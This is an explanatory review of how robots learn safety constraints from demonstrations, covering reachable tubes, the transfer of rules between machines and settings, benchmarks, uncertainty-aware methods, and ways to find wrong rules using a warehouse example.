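In Kim and colleagues' game, the cost, its multiplier λ and the policy are separate unknowns. Hugessen and colleagues suggested in 2024 that the cost and multiplier could be merged into a single correction to the reward, and reported that this simpler method performed well. Yue and colleagues call it inverse reward correction. The aim is to find a correction Δr that makes the expert's policy optimal under the reward r + Δr.

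The simpler method needs less data, at least according to the available bounds. Apart from other constants, Yue and colleagues' upper bound on the number of samples is larger for separate costs by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

This ratio is about 11 for the discount factor of 0.7 used in the grid experiments, and 10,000 for a discount factor of 0.99. It compares two upper bounds, so the real requirements may not differ this much, but the folded method did converge sooner in the experiments.

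A correction folded into the reward is a penalty, so a change in the reward can outweigh it. In one of Yue and colleagues' examples, a correction of −3 on a forbidden square makes an agent take a detour when the goal is worth 10, but not once the goal is worth slightly more than 12. In the new setting the goal is worth 20, so the agent crosses the forbidden square.

Yue and colleagues then compared the two methods on four seven-by-seven grids. The reward for reaching the goal was 1 during learning and 2, 7, 7 and 15 in the new settings, where the share of random moves also rose from 5% to 10%. In the new settings, the corrections folded into the reward produced policies that entered forbidden squares. With separate costs, violations fell to zero and the reward approached the expert's.

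Some of those increases are very large, but a modest one can also make the folded correction unsafe. In another test, the researchers allowed a small average cost and changed only the value of the goal on one of the grids. The folded correction was safe at 1.4 but unsafe at 1.6, while the separate cost was safe at every value up to 2. With the simulated half-cheetah, they raised the reward by only 10% and added noise to the robot's observations. The folded correction again failed to prevent violations, and the separate cost did better, although this comparison used only three training runs.

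Separate costs can also fail if the constraint limits only the average cost. Suppose a forbidden square has a true cost of 1 and the limit is 0.8 (ignoring a discount that applies equally to every number here). The expert avoids the square because crossing it would exceed the limit. A learned cost of 0.85 explains this equally well, because it also exceeds 0.8. If attempts to enter the square succeed only 90% of the time in the new setting, the expected learned cost falls to 0.765. This is under the limit, so the robot makes the attempt, even though the expected true cost is 0.9 and still exceeds the limit.

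| Form of the learned rule | After a change of reward | After a change of dynamics |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty folded into the reward | can become too weak | can become too weak |
| Limit on average cost | stayed safe in the test with higher rewards | can become too weak |
| Hard ban | still holds | still holds, but may cover the wrong states |

Yue and colleagues also give an upper bound on the reward lost when a separate cost is used in a new setting. The bound grows with the error in the learned cost and the difference between the old and new dynamics. It holds when the true constraint is the same in both settings and every allowed state gets at least a minimum share of visits.

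### When it is too late to stop

A machine can be obeying a rule at this moment and already be unable to avoid breaking it, a distinction that *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) illustrates with braking. Suppose a delivery vehicle crosses the warehouse yard towards a wall at speed v. If its brakes slow it by a metres per second every second, it needs this distance to stop:

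$$d=\frac{v^2}{2a}$$

At 10 m/s, a vehicle that brakes at 5 m/s² needs 10 metres to stop, and one that brakes at 2 m/s² needs 25. If both are heading for a wall 15 metres away, the first can still stop in time, but the second can no longer avoid a crash.

The failure set contains the states in which the vehicle is touching the wall, and it is the same for both vehicles. The backward reachable tube contains every state from which a given vehicle can no longer avoid failure. At 10 metres per second, the tube extends 10 metres from the wall for the first vehicle and 25 metres for the second.

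*Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (Qadri, Swamy and colleagues, 2025) examines which of these sets constraint learning recovers. It begins with a lemma that an expert who avoids only the failure set has the same best policies as one who avoids the entire tube. Every run that enters the tube goes on to fail, and the tube includes the failure set, so a run that avoids either one also avoids the other. We therefore cannot tell from demonstrations whether a driver was avoiding the wall itself or every state from which a crash was inevitable.

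Their theorem is about an idealised version of the game between a policy and a constraint. The first policy has no constraint and, thanks to the randomness bonus, some chance of visiting every state. The learner then trains a classifier to separate this policy's states from the expert's. With v_π(s) and v_E(s) again for their visits to state s, the ideal classifier's score is

$$\hat c(s)=\log\frac{v_\pi(s)}{v_E(s)}$$

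The expert never enters the tube, so v_E is zero there and the score is infinite. The theorem assumes that the expert's behaviour is random enough to cover every state outside the tube, so the score is finite everywhere else and the learner finds exactly the tube in a single round.

This depends heavily on full coverage, which Qadri and colleagues say is difficult to guarantee. Demonstrations of many tasks make it more plausible, because a safe state is then covered if any one of the experts visits it. Safe states that no expert visited also get an infinite score, so the learned set includes them along with the tube. The lemma also assumes that a crash is certain from inside the tube. But the tube's formal definition allows for the worst possible disturbance, such as a gust of wind at the wrong moment, so a driver on a calm day might pass through part of it unharmed.

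Qadri and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated car-like robot that had to avoid a round obstacle of radius 1. The robot had a built-in forward speed of 0.6, which an agile version could adjust by up to 1.5 in either direction and a sluggish version by up to 0.7. The same limits applied to their turning rates. Disturbances could push either version at up to 0.6 along each axis, or about 0.85 diagonally. The agile robot could reverse at 0.9, slightly faster than the strongest push. The sluggish one could reverse at only 0.1, so a strong push could carry it into the obstacle even while it was reversing at full speed.

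For each version, the researchers collected about 200 expert demonstrations with different starts and goals and ran Kim and colleagues' multi-task method on them. They also computed the true tubes on a grid of eight million states. The true tube was larger for the sluggish robot, and each learned constraint resembled its own robot's tube. Qadri and colleagues attribute the remaining errors to places the experts rarely visited. They argue that earlier studies overlooked the difference between the tube and the obstacle because those studies mostly used agile robots, for which the two are nearly the same.

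The learner can recover the tube only if its state description includes speed and direction. If it recorded only positions, it would conclude from one slow vehicle passing close to the wall that this position is safe at any speed.

### Moving a rule between machines

A rule learned on a sluggish machine is too restrictive for a more agile one. Suppose a vehicle that can brake at 5 m/s² uses a rule learned on one that can brake at only 2 m/s². At 20 metres from a wall, the rule limits it to 8.9 m/s, although it could stop in time from 14.1 m/s. If a task requires states that are safe for the new vehicle but forbidden by the rule, the vehicle may have no permitted way to complete it.

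Transfer in the other direction can be harmless. If the original machine could stop instantly, its tube would equal the failure set, and the learned rule would forbid only contact with the wall. A slower vehicle that plans under its own dynamics will begin braking 25 metres away without any extra rule, because every plan that brakes later hits the wall. By the lemma, it behaves as if it had learned its own tube.

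Qadri and colleagues also conclude that a rule moved from a moderately agile machine to a sluggish one will make the sluggish machine too cautious, because it must avoid every state from which it would be unable to stay out of the old tube. That seems too strong, because they assume that the old tube lies inside the new machine's own tube. A machine that can stay out of its own tube therefore stays out of the old one too. In the vehicle example, a vehicle that brakes at 2 m/s² from 25 metres away has slowed to 7.7 metres per second after 10 metres. At that speed, the rule from the better-braking vehicle requires a gap of 6 metres, and 15 remain. The inherited rule never makes the vehicle brake earlier. It could add caution if neither machine is more agile in every respect, for instance if the old one turned poorly and the new one brakes poorly.

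All of this assumes that the new machine plans far enough ahead. If engineers instead use the inherited rule only to trigger the brakes when the vehicle is about to enter a forbidden state, the slower vehicle would start braking 10 metres from the wall and hit it at 7.7 metres per second. A planner that looks only two seconds ahead also fails, because its plan covers 20 metres and the vehicle needs 25 to stop.

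The maze experiments of Zhang and colleagues give a mild example. Their simulated robots had momentum, but the planner ignored it when drawing routes across a map of allowed cells. Even with a perfect map, the robots spent 1.8%, 3.2% and 6.0% of their time in forbidden areas in three of the four mazes. Zhang and colleagues explain that the controller following the route could clip the corners in the mazes with rectangular obstacles. With the learned maps, the robots spent 4.2% to 9.3% of their time in forbidden areas across all four mazes. Some of those violations probably also came from the route-following rather than from errors in the learned constraint.

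### Separating the obstacle from the machine

As future work, Qadri and colleagues suggest recovering the failure set by collecting demonstrations on machines with different dynamics, learning a constraint from each machine, and forbidding only the states that every constraint forbids. Every machine's tube contains the failure set, so the intersection of the tubes does too.

The choice of machines would matter more than their number. If one machine is more agile than the rest in every way, its tube lies inside all the others, so the intersection is that tube. Combining the rules of the two delivery vehicles would leave the 10-metre zone of the better one, and adding slower vehicles would not shrink it. It would be better to combine machines with different strengths, such as one that brakes well and one that turns well.

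Keeping only the bans learned on every machine could, like pooling tasks, remove false bans caused by gaps in coverage. But if careless demonstrators on one machine break a real ban, it could be lost for every machine.

Researchers already use a similar strategy to learn rewards. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) builds on earlier findings that a learned reward can transfer to new dynamics if experts demonstrate the task under dynamics that differ enough from each other. Its method first cycles through all the available dynamics to get a reliable estimate, then requests demonstrations under whichever dynamics should reduce the remaining uncertainty most. This greatly reduced the number of demonstrations needed in the paper's experiments. The method learns rewards, so it doesn't test the intersection idea for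 constraints, but it suggests that engineers should choose the machines deliberately.

If the machine stays the same, a learned tube can be more useful than the failure set, because it gives a controller advance warning. Yang and Sibai use it this way in *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning*. A control barrier function B assigns a number to each state x, and the controller can keep the machine safe as long as the number starts at zero or above. At every moment, a filter picks the control u that is closest to the ordinary controller's choice and satisfies

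$$\dot B(x,u)+\alpha(B(x))\ge 0$$

Here Ḃ is the rate at which B changes, and α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. The condition lets B fall quickly when the machine is far from danger, more slowly as it gets closer, and not at all at the boundary.

To train such a function, engineers need examples of safe and unsafe states. Yang and Sibai learn a constraint from demonstrations and use it to label states from simulated runs. They compared the resulting filters with filters trained on the true labels:

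| Task | Collisions, learned labels | Collisions, true labels | Goals reached, learned labels | Goals reached, true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot that can stop instantly | 0% | 0% | 80.6% | 86.2% |
| Inverted pendulum | 0.2% | 0.6% | 99.8% | 99.4% |
| Car at constant speed | 1.8% | 0.3% | 97.6% | 99.6% |
| Quadrotor | 17.1% | 1.5% | 77.2% | 98.0% |

The learned labels worked about as well as the true ones for the pendulum and the car, but much worse for the quadrotor. A shortcut that speeds up training accounts for part of that difference. Without the shortcut, the quadrotor collided in 9.3% of runs and reached its goal in 87.6%.

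For the robot that can stop instantly, the tube is identical to the obstacle, so this case shows the coverage problem separately from the dynamics. The learned constraint marked the obstacle as unsafe, but it also marked open space further away as unsafe because the experts had mostly travelled close to the obstacle. Yang and Sibai note that a similar error occurs when an expert departs from the ordinary controller's route for reasons other than safety. In all four tasks, the filter ran on the same system that produced the demonstrations, so the results do not measure transfer between machines.

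### New surroundings

A learned rule can also fail when the robot and its task stay the same but the building changes. A rule that bans specific coordinates, such as the square 12 metres from the entrance and 4 metres from the wall, would be useless in a building where the wet floor is somewhere else. A ban on blue floor would transfer better, but only if blue means the same thing in both buildings. If slippery areas are blue in the first warehouse but walkways are blue in the second, the robot will avoid the walkways and drive over the slippery areas.

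Rules about order can fail in a less obvious way. Suppose the robot has learned the dock rule correctly from a later set of recordings, as the automaton that moves from "clear" to "truck moving" at one beep and back at the next. The second warehouse has two loading bays. When one truck starts to reverse, its beep moves the automaton to "truck moving". When a second truck starts, its beep moves the automaton back to "clear" while both trucks are reversing. The rule was right in the first building only because no more than one truck could reverse at a time, and the automaton doesn't include that condition.

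Qadri and colleagues suggest that constraints might also transfer better if they are learned from features that don't depend on the dynamics. The choice of features matters just as much in new surroundings, and Cho and colleagues rely heavily on it to transfer temporal-logic rules. Their method, inverse logic-constraint learning, uses measurements such as the distance to the nearest red region, which keep their meaning when the regions move.

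In its version of Kim and colleagues' game, the constraint player finds a formula with a genetic algorithm:

1. Start with a population of simple formulas, each combining one or two measurements with a temporal operator such as "always" or "until", plus some more complicated random ones.
2. Choose the best thresholds for each formula, such as how near the robot may come to a red region. Then score the formula by the runs it rejects.
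3. Keep the best formulas. Create new ones by swapping parts between them, replacing or deleting parts, and inserting operators.
4. After a few generations, train a policy to earn as much reward as it can while obeying the best formula. Add its runs to the collection and return to step 1.

Training a policy in step 4 is difficult because a formula is checked against a complete run, which doesn't show which step broke it. Cho and colleagues spread the penalty for a violation evenly over all the steps of the run. For each state-action pair, the learner then averages this penalty over the recorded runs that contain the pair, so pairs that appear mostly in runs that violate the formula get higher penalties. After several rounds, the method returns the formula whose policy best matches the experts' actions.

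Cho and colleagues tested the method on four simulated tasks. In the first, a robot had to avoid red regions at all times and blue ones until it reached a green one. In the second, it had to visit red, green and blue regions in that order. The third required wiping a surface with enough force between two points and without contact elsewhere. The fourth required pushing a thin peg into a shallow hole while keeping the peg in contact with both the hole and the gripper at the right stages. The learner received 20 demonstrations for each navigation task and 100 for each of the others.

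In the new environments, the navigation area was 1.5 times larger and had different regions, and the wiping surface was wavy. The holes were tilted 45 or 90 degrees in either direction, compared with at most 10 degrees in the demonstrations. In each environment, the researchers trained a new policy to obey the learned rule and counted a run as a violation if it broke the true rule at any step.

The comparison included three methods that learn numerical constraints, among them those of Anwar and colleagues and Kim and colleagues. All three broke the true rule in more than 85.9% of runs on every task. So did two imitation methods, except that one broke it less often when wiping, largely because it often got stuck at the start. Inverse logic-constraint learning had the lowest violation rate on every task, but it still broke the rule in 63.3% of runs with the peg. Most of those violations were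 slight.

The numerical methods had the same measurements, so a poor choice of features doesn't explain their poor results. The robot may enter a blue region only after reaching green, and a cost function that depends only on the current measurements cannot express this rule. Even in the original surroundings, these methods broke the rules much more often than Cho and colleagues' method. The comparison is therefore better evidence that rules about order need memory than that numerical constraints in general transfer badly.

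The 63.3% combines errors in the formula with errors in the policy, because the training method lets a policy trade some violations for reward. To separate the two, Cho and colleagues took an example formula from each task and checked 1,000 runs that fully obeyed it:

| Task | One difference between the learned and true rules | Runs that broke the true rule |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid red, and blue until green | must stay 0.205 from red instead of 0.2 | 1.3% |
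| Red, then green, then blue | 0.061 from red counts as a visit, instead of 0.06 | 18.5% |
| Wiping | needs a force of 1.661 instead of 1.6 | 0% |
| Peg in a shallow hole | adds an upper limit of 39.44° on a tilt that has only a lower limit | 11.2% |

For the peg, the rate is far below 63.3%, so most of the violations probably came from the policy. The formulas contain small errors of both kinds. The extra margin around red and the upper limit on tilt are spurious constraints. The looser definition of a visit to red is a missing constraint. Even a small one can matter, because an efficient robot gains nothing by going closer than the learned rule requires, so it could turn back at 0.0605, which satisfies that rule but violates the true one.

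Cho and colleagues also tried the peg rule on a real seven-jointed arm, with holes tilted by 90, 60 and −25 degrees. The arm inserted the peg and kept stable contact in each case. The rule could carry over to a hole at 90 degrees because the peg's position and tilt were measured relative to the hole. If tilt had been measured relative to the floor, the same threshold would have described a completely different movement. The skill of following the rule did not carry over, so the arm needed about four hours of training on the real equipment for each hole. Cho and colleagues present the trial as a qualitative demonstration and report no violation rates.

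## How can a wrong rule be found before it is used?

Cho and colleagues could count violations because they had written the true rules. A warehouse owner has only the recordings and the learned rules, so someone has to find the errors another way. Even when researchers know the true rules, some of the usual scores miss both kinds of error.

### Scoring the robot and scoring the rule

The 2022 benchmark of Liu and colleagues scores a robot's behaviour under the learned rule in two ways. The violation rate is the share of runs in which the robot breaks the true rule at least once, and the feasible reward is the reward it collects before its first violation. Anwar and colleagues instead counted violations per time step, which gives much smaller numbers. A robot that breaks the rule once in every 1,000-step run has a violation rate of 100% by Liu's definition and 0.1% by Anwar's.

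Other scores compare the learned unsafe set Û with the true one, U:

$$\text{precision}=\frac{|\hat U\cap U|}{|\hat U|},\qquad \text{recall}=\frac{|\hat U\cap U|}{|U|}$$

Spurious constraints lower precision and missing constraints lower recall. Both lower the overlap score that Zhang and colleagues used for their mazes. *Constraint Inference in Control Tasks from Expert Demonstrations via Inverse Optimization* measures the same errors by how much of the safe region and how much of the unsafe region the learned rule allows.

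Suppose the warehouse floor has 100 squares and a truck is reversing. The true rules forbid eight wet squares and four dock squares. The robot has learned to avoid all eight wet squares (ignoring the clipped corner) but not the dock squares. It also avoids 22 safe squares, four to the right of the pillar and 18 in the east aisle. The learned rules have a precision of 8/30, or 27%, and a recall of 8/12, or 67%. Their overlap with the true rules is 8/34, or 24%, where 34 is the number of squares forbidden by either set of rules.

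If the owner tests this robot on the orders from the recorded week, when no truck came, the robot takes the main aisle, passes the pillar on the left and fills every order as fast as the true rules permit. It has a violation rate of zero and earns the highest possible reward, even though the learned rule is wrong about 26 squares.

When the rule is a neural network, precision and recall also depend on a cutoff. In *Learning Constraint Network from Demonstrations via Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Memory Replay*, Peng and Billard (2024) train a network to estimate the probability that a state came from a demonstration rather than the robot's own runs. They forbid every state that scores at most f/2, where f is the share of allowed states in the data that came from demonstrations, and they adjust f by hand. A state that scores 0.3 is allowed if f is 0.5 but forbidden if f is 0.8, so adjusting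 f can enlarge or shrink the unsafe set without changing the network.

Peng and Billard also describe how a network can lose a correct ban during training, because the robot's new runs no longer visit the forbidden area. To prevent this, they store the states most likely to be unsafe and reuse them in later rounds.

### A benchmark with known rules

Because nobody knows the true rules that human drivers follow, Liu and colleagues chose the rules themselves, trained simulated experts to obey them, and hid them from the learning methods. For the highway tasks, they divided recordings of German traffic into 3,041 short scenarios and replaced one real car in each with a simulated one. One rule limits the simulated car's speed to 40 metres per second, and the other requires it to stay at least 20 metres from other cars.

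| Method | Runs that broke the speed rule | Reward, speed task | Runs that broke the distance rule | Reward, distance task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial, with large penalties | 14% | −19 | 19% | −17 |
| Plain classifier | 33% | −0.3 | 33% | 3.8 |
| Neural maximum likelihood | 31% | 1.0 | 41% | 2.2 |
| Distribution over constraints | 24% | −0.9 | 31% | 4.6 |

The adversarial method had the fewest violations but by far the lowest rewards. Its car left the road much more often than the others, which may also have given it less time to break the rule. Two of the other three methods broke a rule in a third or more of runs. The rewards of those three methods had standard deviations of 10 to 12, so the small differences between their averages mean little.

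None of these figures shows whether the learned rule was too strict or too loose, or the car drove badly. Liu and colleagues examined the learned rules directly on four seven-by-seven grids. Three of the four methods produced policies that closely matched the expert's, but the unsafe sets they learned differed greatly from the true ones and were usually too large. Two of those three included a term meant to keep the set small, but it had little effect.

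The benchmark also provides little evidence about rules that don't bind. Liu and colleagues chose thresholds that "matter", meaning that an agent unaware of the rule tends to break it for more reward, while one that knows the rule gives up some reward to obey it. They rejected speed limits of 30 and 35 metres per second because the car was already going faster at the start of many scenarios. They also rejected distances of 40 and 60 metres because even an agent that knew the rule often drove off the road to keep the gap. These choices are sensible for comparing algorithms, but they leave out rules like the one about the dock, so a method could do well on every task and still miss most of the rules that didn't affect its demonstrations.

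### Keeping several possible rules

Most methods return a single rule without showing how much evidence supports each part of it. The fourth method in the table, which Liu and colleagues introduced with the benchmark, instead learns a probability distribution over how permissible each action is in each state. It uses a Beta distribution, which describes an uncertain number between 0 and 1. For example, Beta(2, 2) and Beta(20, 20) both have an average of 0.5, but the second is much narrower because it represents more evidence.

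During training, the robot has to satisfy constraints drawn from these distributions, which makes it more cautious where there is little evidence. It broke the true rule less often than a robot trained with the maximum-likelihood method in six of the benchmark's seven tasks. In the seventh, the ant task, it broke the rule in 2% of runs, while the maximum-likelihood robot broke it in none.

Ganapathi Subramanian, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, let the user choose the level of caution. Let φ be the share of people who would judge a run safe. The method learns a Beta distribution for φ and, for a chosen confidence λ, uses the largest value φ* that satisfies

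$$P(\phi\ge\phi^*)\ge\lambda$$

A neural network compares the run with every demonstration and converts the similarities into fractional counts of safe and unsafe examples. If all the counts are safe ones, the estimates at 90% confidence are:

| Safe examples | Average estimate of φ | Cautious value φ* |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 10% |
| 2 | 75% | 46% |
| 10 | 92% | 81% |
| 50 | 98% | 96% |

With few demonstrations, the cautious value is far below the average, so the learned rule is stricter. More demonstrations bring the two values closer together and loosen the rule. The user can therefore test whether there are enough demonstrations by setting a confidence level and a target reward. The method then learns a rule and trains a policy that obeys it. If the policy earns less than the target, the user collects more demonstrations and tries again.

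In a simulated walking task with the confidence set to 80%, the violation rate eventually fell below 20% whether there were 100, 200 or 300 demonstrations, and the reward increased with the number of demonstrations. When Ganapathi Subramanian and colleagues used 150 demonstrations and raised the confidence from 30% to 90%, both violations and reward fell. With a confidence of 70%, the violation rate fell below 30% in four of five robot tasks. The exception was a pendulum task that was difficult for all the methods.

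These violation rates are consistent with the stated confidence but don't prove it. If 70% of learned rules are at least as strict as the true one and the robot obeys them perfectly, its average violation rate can't exceed 30%. But the rate could be just as low if every learned rule were too loose and the robot rarely did what the learned rule allows but the true one forbids. Ganapathi Subramanian and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes experts never make mistakes and can't guarantee zero violations.

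In the warehouse, this method would miss fewer constraints in rarely visited places but learn more spurious ones. It would close the east aisle, and the test for enough demonstrations would not reveal the mistake, because the robot could reach its target reward on the usual orders without going there. At the pillar, more recordings of the same habit would add no safe examples on the right. The problem is worse at the dock, because if the recorded state leaves out trucks, the method would assign very high confidence to the dock always being safe after 50 ordinary visits.

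### Asking for a particular demonstration

Qiu and colleagues' active method requests demonstrations near uncertain parts of a constraint boundary, so it first has to locate the parts that existing demonstrations reveal. For each step, it checks whether the expert's path could be optimal if no unknown constraint restricted it there. If not, the method records that position as a point on the boundary and estimates the direction in which the constraint pushes the path.

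The next request depends on the shape of the boundary near the uncertain point. If the obstacle bulges outwards, a start and a goal on opposite sides of the bulge make the shortest path bend tightly around it. If the boundary curves inwards, the method looks for a start and a goal along a line at right angles to it. The true shape is unknown, so the method tries both.

The advantage over random starts and goals varies with the obstacle. With a rectangular obstacle and a simpler simulated robot than the robot described earlier, accuracy was 97.6%, compared with 96.9% for random starts and goals. Qiu and colleagues report no accuracy figures for the seven-jointed arm because its space of possible positions is too large to sample well.

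A well-chosen demonstration near a boundary can correct either error. If the expert walks through a place that the learned rule forbids, the ban is wrong. If the expert takes a detour around a place that the rule allows, a prohibition may be missing. The method is weak because it assumes that experts take the shortest permitted path. A worker who habitually passes the pillar on the left might be asked to walk between two points for which the right side is shorter. If the habit is mild, the worker would probably go right and show that the ban is false. If the habit is strong, the worker would still go left, and the method would record a limit that does not exist.

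### Adding an explanation in words

A worker could simply explain that everyone passes on the left out of habit. Gupta, Komp and colleagues (2024), in *Integrating Explanations in Learning LTL Specifications from Demonstrations*, combine such descriptions with recordings to learn temporal-logic rules. Their tool, Janaka, uses the explanation to choose among the many rules that fit the same recordings:

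1. A language model reads the recordings and the explanation and proposes five formulas.
2. Janaka scores how well each formula fits the recordings, and accepts the best one if its score is high enough.
3. Otherwise, it removes parts of the best formulas to create templates.
4. A solver fills in the gaps with whatever gives the highest score.

Gupta and colleagues tested the tool on 17 rules and judged the final formula good enough to express the original intent for 16 of them. The solver had improved the language model's formula in 12 cases. Without the explanation, the language model struggled to produce anything useful. The solver also found nothing useful within its time limit when it started from an empty template.

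One example shows how both errors can remain. The explanation was that users who log in stay logged in until they log out or their session expires. The language model, ChatGPT 4.0, wrote "at some point" where the rule needed "always". Its formula was true of any run with at least one step without a login, so it enforced almost none of the rule. Janaka's replacement fit the recordings much better but was too strict. At every step after the first login, the user had to be active, be logging out or be reaching the end of a session. A user who logged out and then did nothing for one step would break the rule.

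Improving a formula's fit can also take it further from its intended meaning. For a home security rule, Janaka raised the fit score from 1.72 to 4.97, but the researchers' own grade for the formula fell from 3.75 to 2.5 out of 5.

The test was also easier than a real warehouse would be, because the researchers wrote each explanation from the correct formula. It mainly measured how well the tool translated a complete description, which more recent language models would probably do better. In practice, people leave things out. An explanation can remove the false ban at the pillar. It can also supply the dock rule, even though no truck appears in the recordings, but only if the worker thinks to mention trucks.

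### Watching a partner's reactions

When people work together, their actions also show what they know about each other's limits. In *Watch, Infer, Coordinate*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) study two robots carrying an object, one of which has hidden physical limits, such as a joint that turns only part of the way. If that robot never makes a certain movement, the movement may be impossible or just unnecessary. If the other robot makes an extra effort to compensate, that suggests the movement is impossible.

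The method starts with a finite list of possible limits. For each candidate, it predicts how both robots would act if that limit were real, then scores how well the prediction matches what they did. The scores become probabilities, and a new helper uses them to plan a different task with the limited robot. In the most complex setting, two robot arms on moving bases, there were 475 candidates. The error below is the share of entries that differ between the inferred and true limits:

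| Demonstrations | Error, using both robots' actions | Error, using only the limited robot's actions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.190 | 0.201 |
| 2 | 0.130 | 0.148 |
| 4 | 0.069 | 0.090 |
| 8 | 0.009 | 0.042 |

With one demonstration, using the partner's actions made no clear difference, since the gap is much smaller than the uncertainty in either figure, but with eight demonstrations it helped more. In a setting with two fixed arms, using both robots' actions roughly halved the error regardless of the number of demonstrations.

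The better estimates also improved planning. On new tasks with obstacles, the helper with a moving base succeeded in 63% of trials using these estimates, compared with 26% with no information about the limits and 70% with the exact limits.

These results come from favourable conditions. The learner was given the goals, the dynamics and how the robots chose their actions, and its list always included the true limit. The hidden limits were also physical, so the robots could not break them, whereas a worker can break a safety rule.

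If the method carried over to such rules, a partner's reactions could reveal a missing constraint that one worker's movements do not. For example, if two people carry a long shelf and the person at the back swings wide so that the person at the front can stay off the wet floor, the extra effort is evidence of a rule against stepping there. But two colleagues with the same habit at the pillar would accommodate each other, so their reactions could strengthen the false ban. Reactions would also not reveal the dock rule while no truck was there, because nobody would react to it.

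### Questions for the warehouse staff

Asking a direct question can distinguish a habit from a rule without waiting for a situation that reveals the difference. *Overcoming Over-Fitting in Constraint Acquisition via Query-Driven Interactive Refinement* (Balafas, Tsouros and colleagues, 2025) uses such questions in constraint programming, where software solves problems such as timetables and puzzles from a list of rules.

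One of their examples is a four-by-four Sudoku. A program given two completed grids might wrongly infer that the main diagonal must contain four different numbers, because it does in both grids. One in six valid grids has this property, so two random grids both have it about 3% of the time. Such a coincidence is unlikely for any one pattern, but a program that checks many patterns will often find one that fits by chance.

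To test the diagonal rule, the program can create a grid that obeys every other rule but repeats a number on the diagonal, and ask whether it is valid. The answer changes the program's confidence in that rule. If the program rejects a rule, it looks for a smaller version that might still be true. It then asks a final round of questions to find simple rules it missed. Balafas and colleagues found that testing the inferred rules this way was crucial for learning accurate models from few examples.

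The same approach works for the warehouse. An engineer groups neighbouring forbidden squares so that one question covers the whole east aisle. Each question describes a situation where the robot would break only one learned ban. The engineer also asks about any places next to a ban if only one or two people crossed them, since those crossings may have been violations.

Missing rules need a different kind of question because they don't appear among the learned rules. The engineer can list conditions that never occurred during the recorded week, such as a reversing truck, a fire alarm or a power cut, and ask what the robot may do in each. The engineer can also ask an open question about busy places, such as "Is there any time when nobody may go in here?", which could reveal the dock rule even if the engineer has never thought about trucks.

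| Question | Answer | Change to the learned rules |
|---|---|---|
| May the robot cross the middle of the wet floor to save time? | No | Keep the ban |
| One person crossed this corner of the wet floor. Is that allowed? | No, they were in a hurry | Extend the ban to the corner |
| If a pallet blocks the left of the pillar, may the robot pass on the right? | Yes, we just never do | Remove the ban |
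| May the robot fetch an order from the east aisle? | Yes | Remove the ban |
| Is there any time when nobody may enter the dock? | Yes, when a truck is reversing | Add a ban that depends on trucks |

In the second warehouse, where a door opens into the path on the right of the pillar, the staff would answer the third question differently even though the recordings are identical. The engineer should ask for a reason as well, because "there is a door" is much better evidence of a hazard than "we have always done it that way". They should also ask whether two trucks can reverse at once, because the two-beep automaton fails if they can.

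Once someone explains that staff pass the pillar on the left out of habit, the engineer should discard the assumption that half of them would go right if there were no ban. The strong evidence for the ban came from that wrong assumption, and keeping it means collecting more answers to outweigh it. Suppose staff answer correctly 95% of the time. If the false ban has a 1% prior probability, the 20 recordings at the pillar leave it favoured by about 10,600 to 1. One answer that the right-hand side is allowed divides these odds by 19, which still leaves the ban 99.8% likely. Four independent answers would be needed to make it improbable.

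Staff can also be wrong, especially about places they never visit. Before the engineer opens the east aisle based on one answer, someone should walk down it and check the floor for holes.
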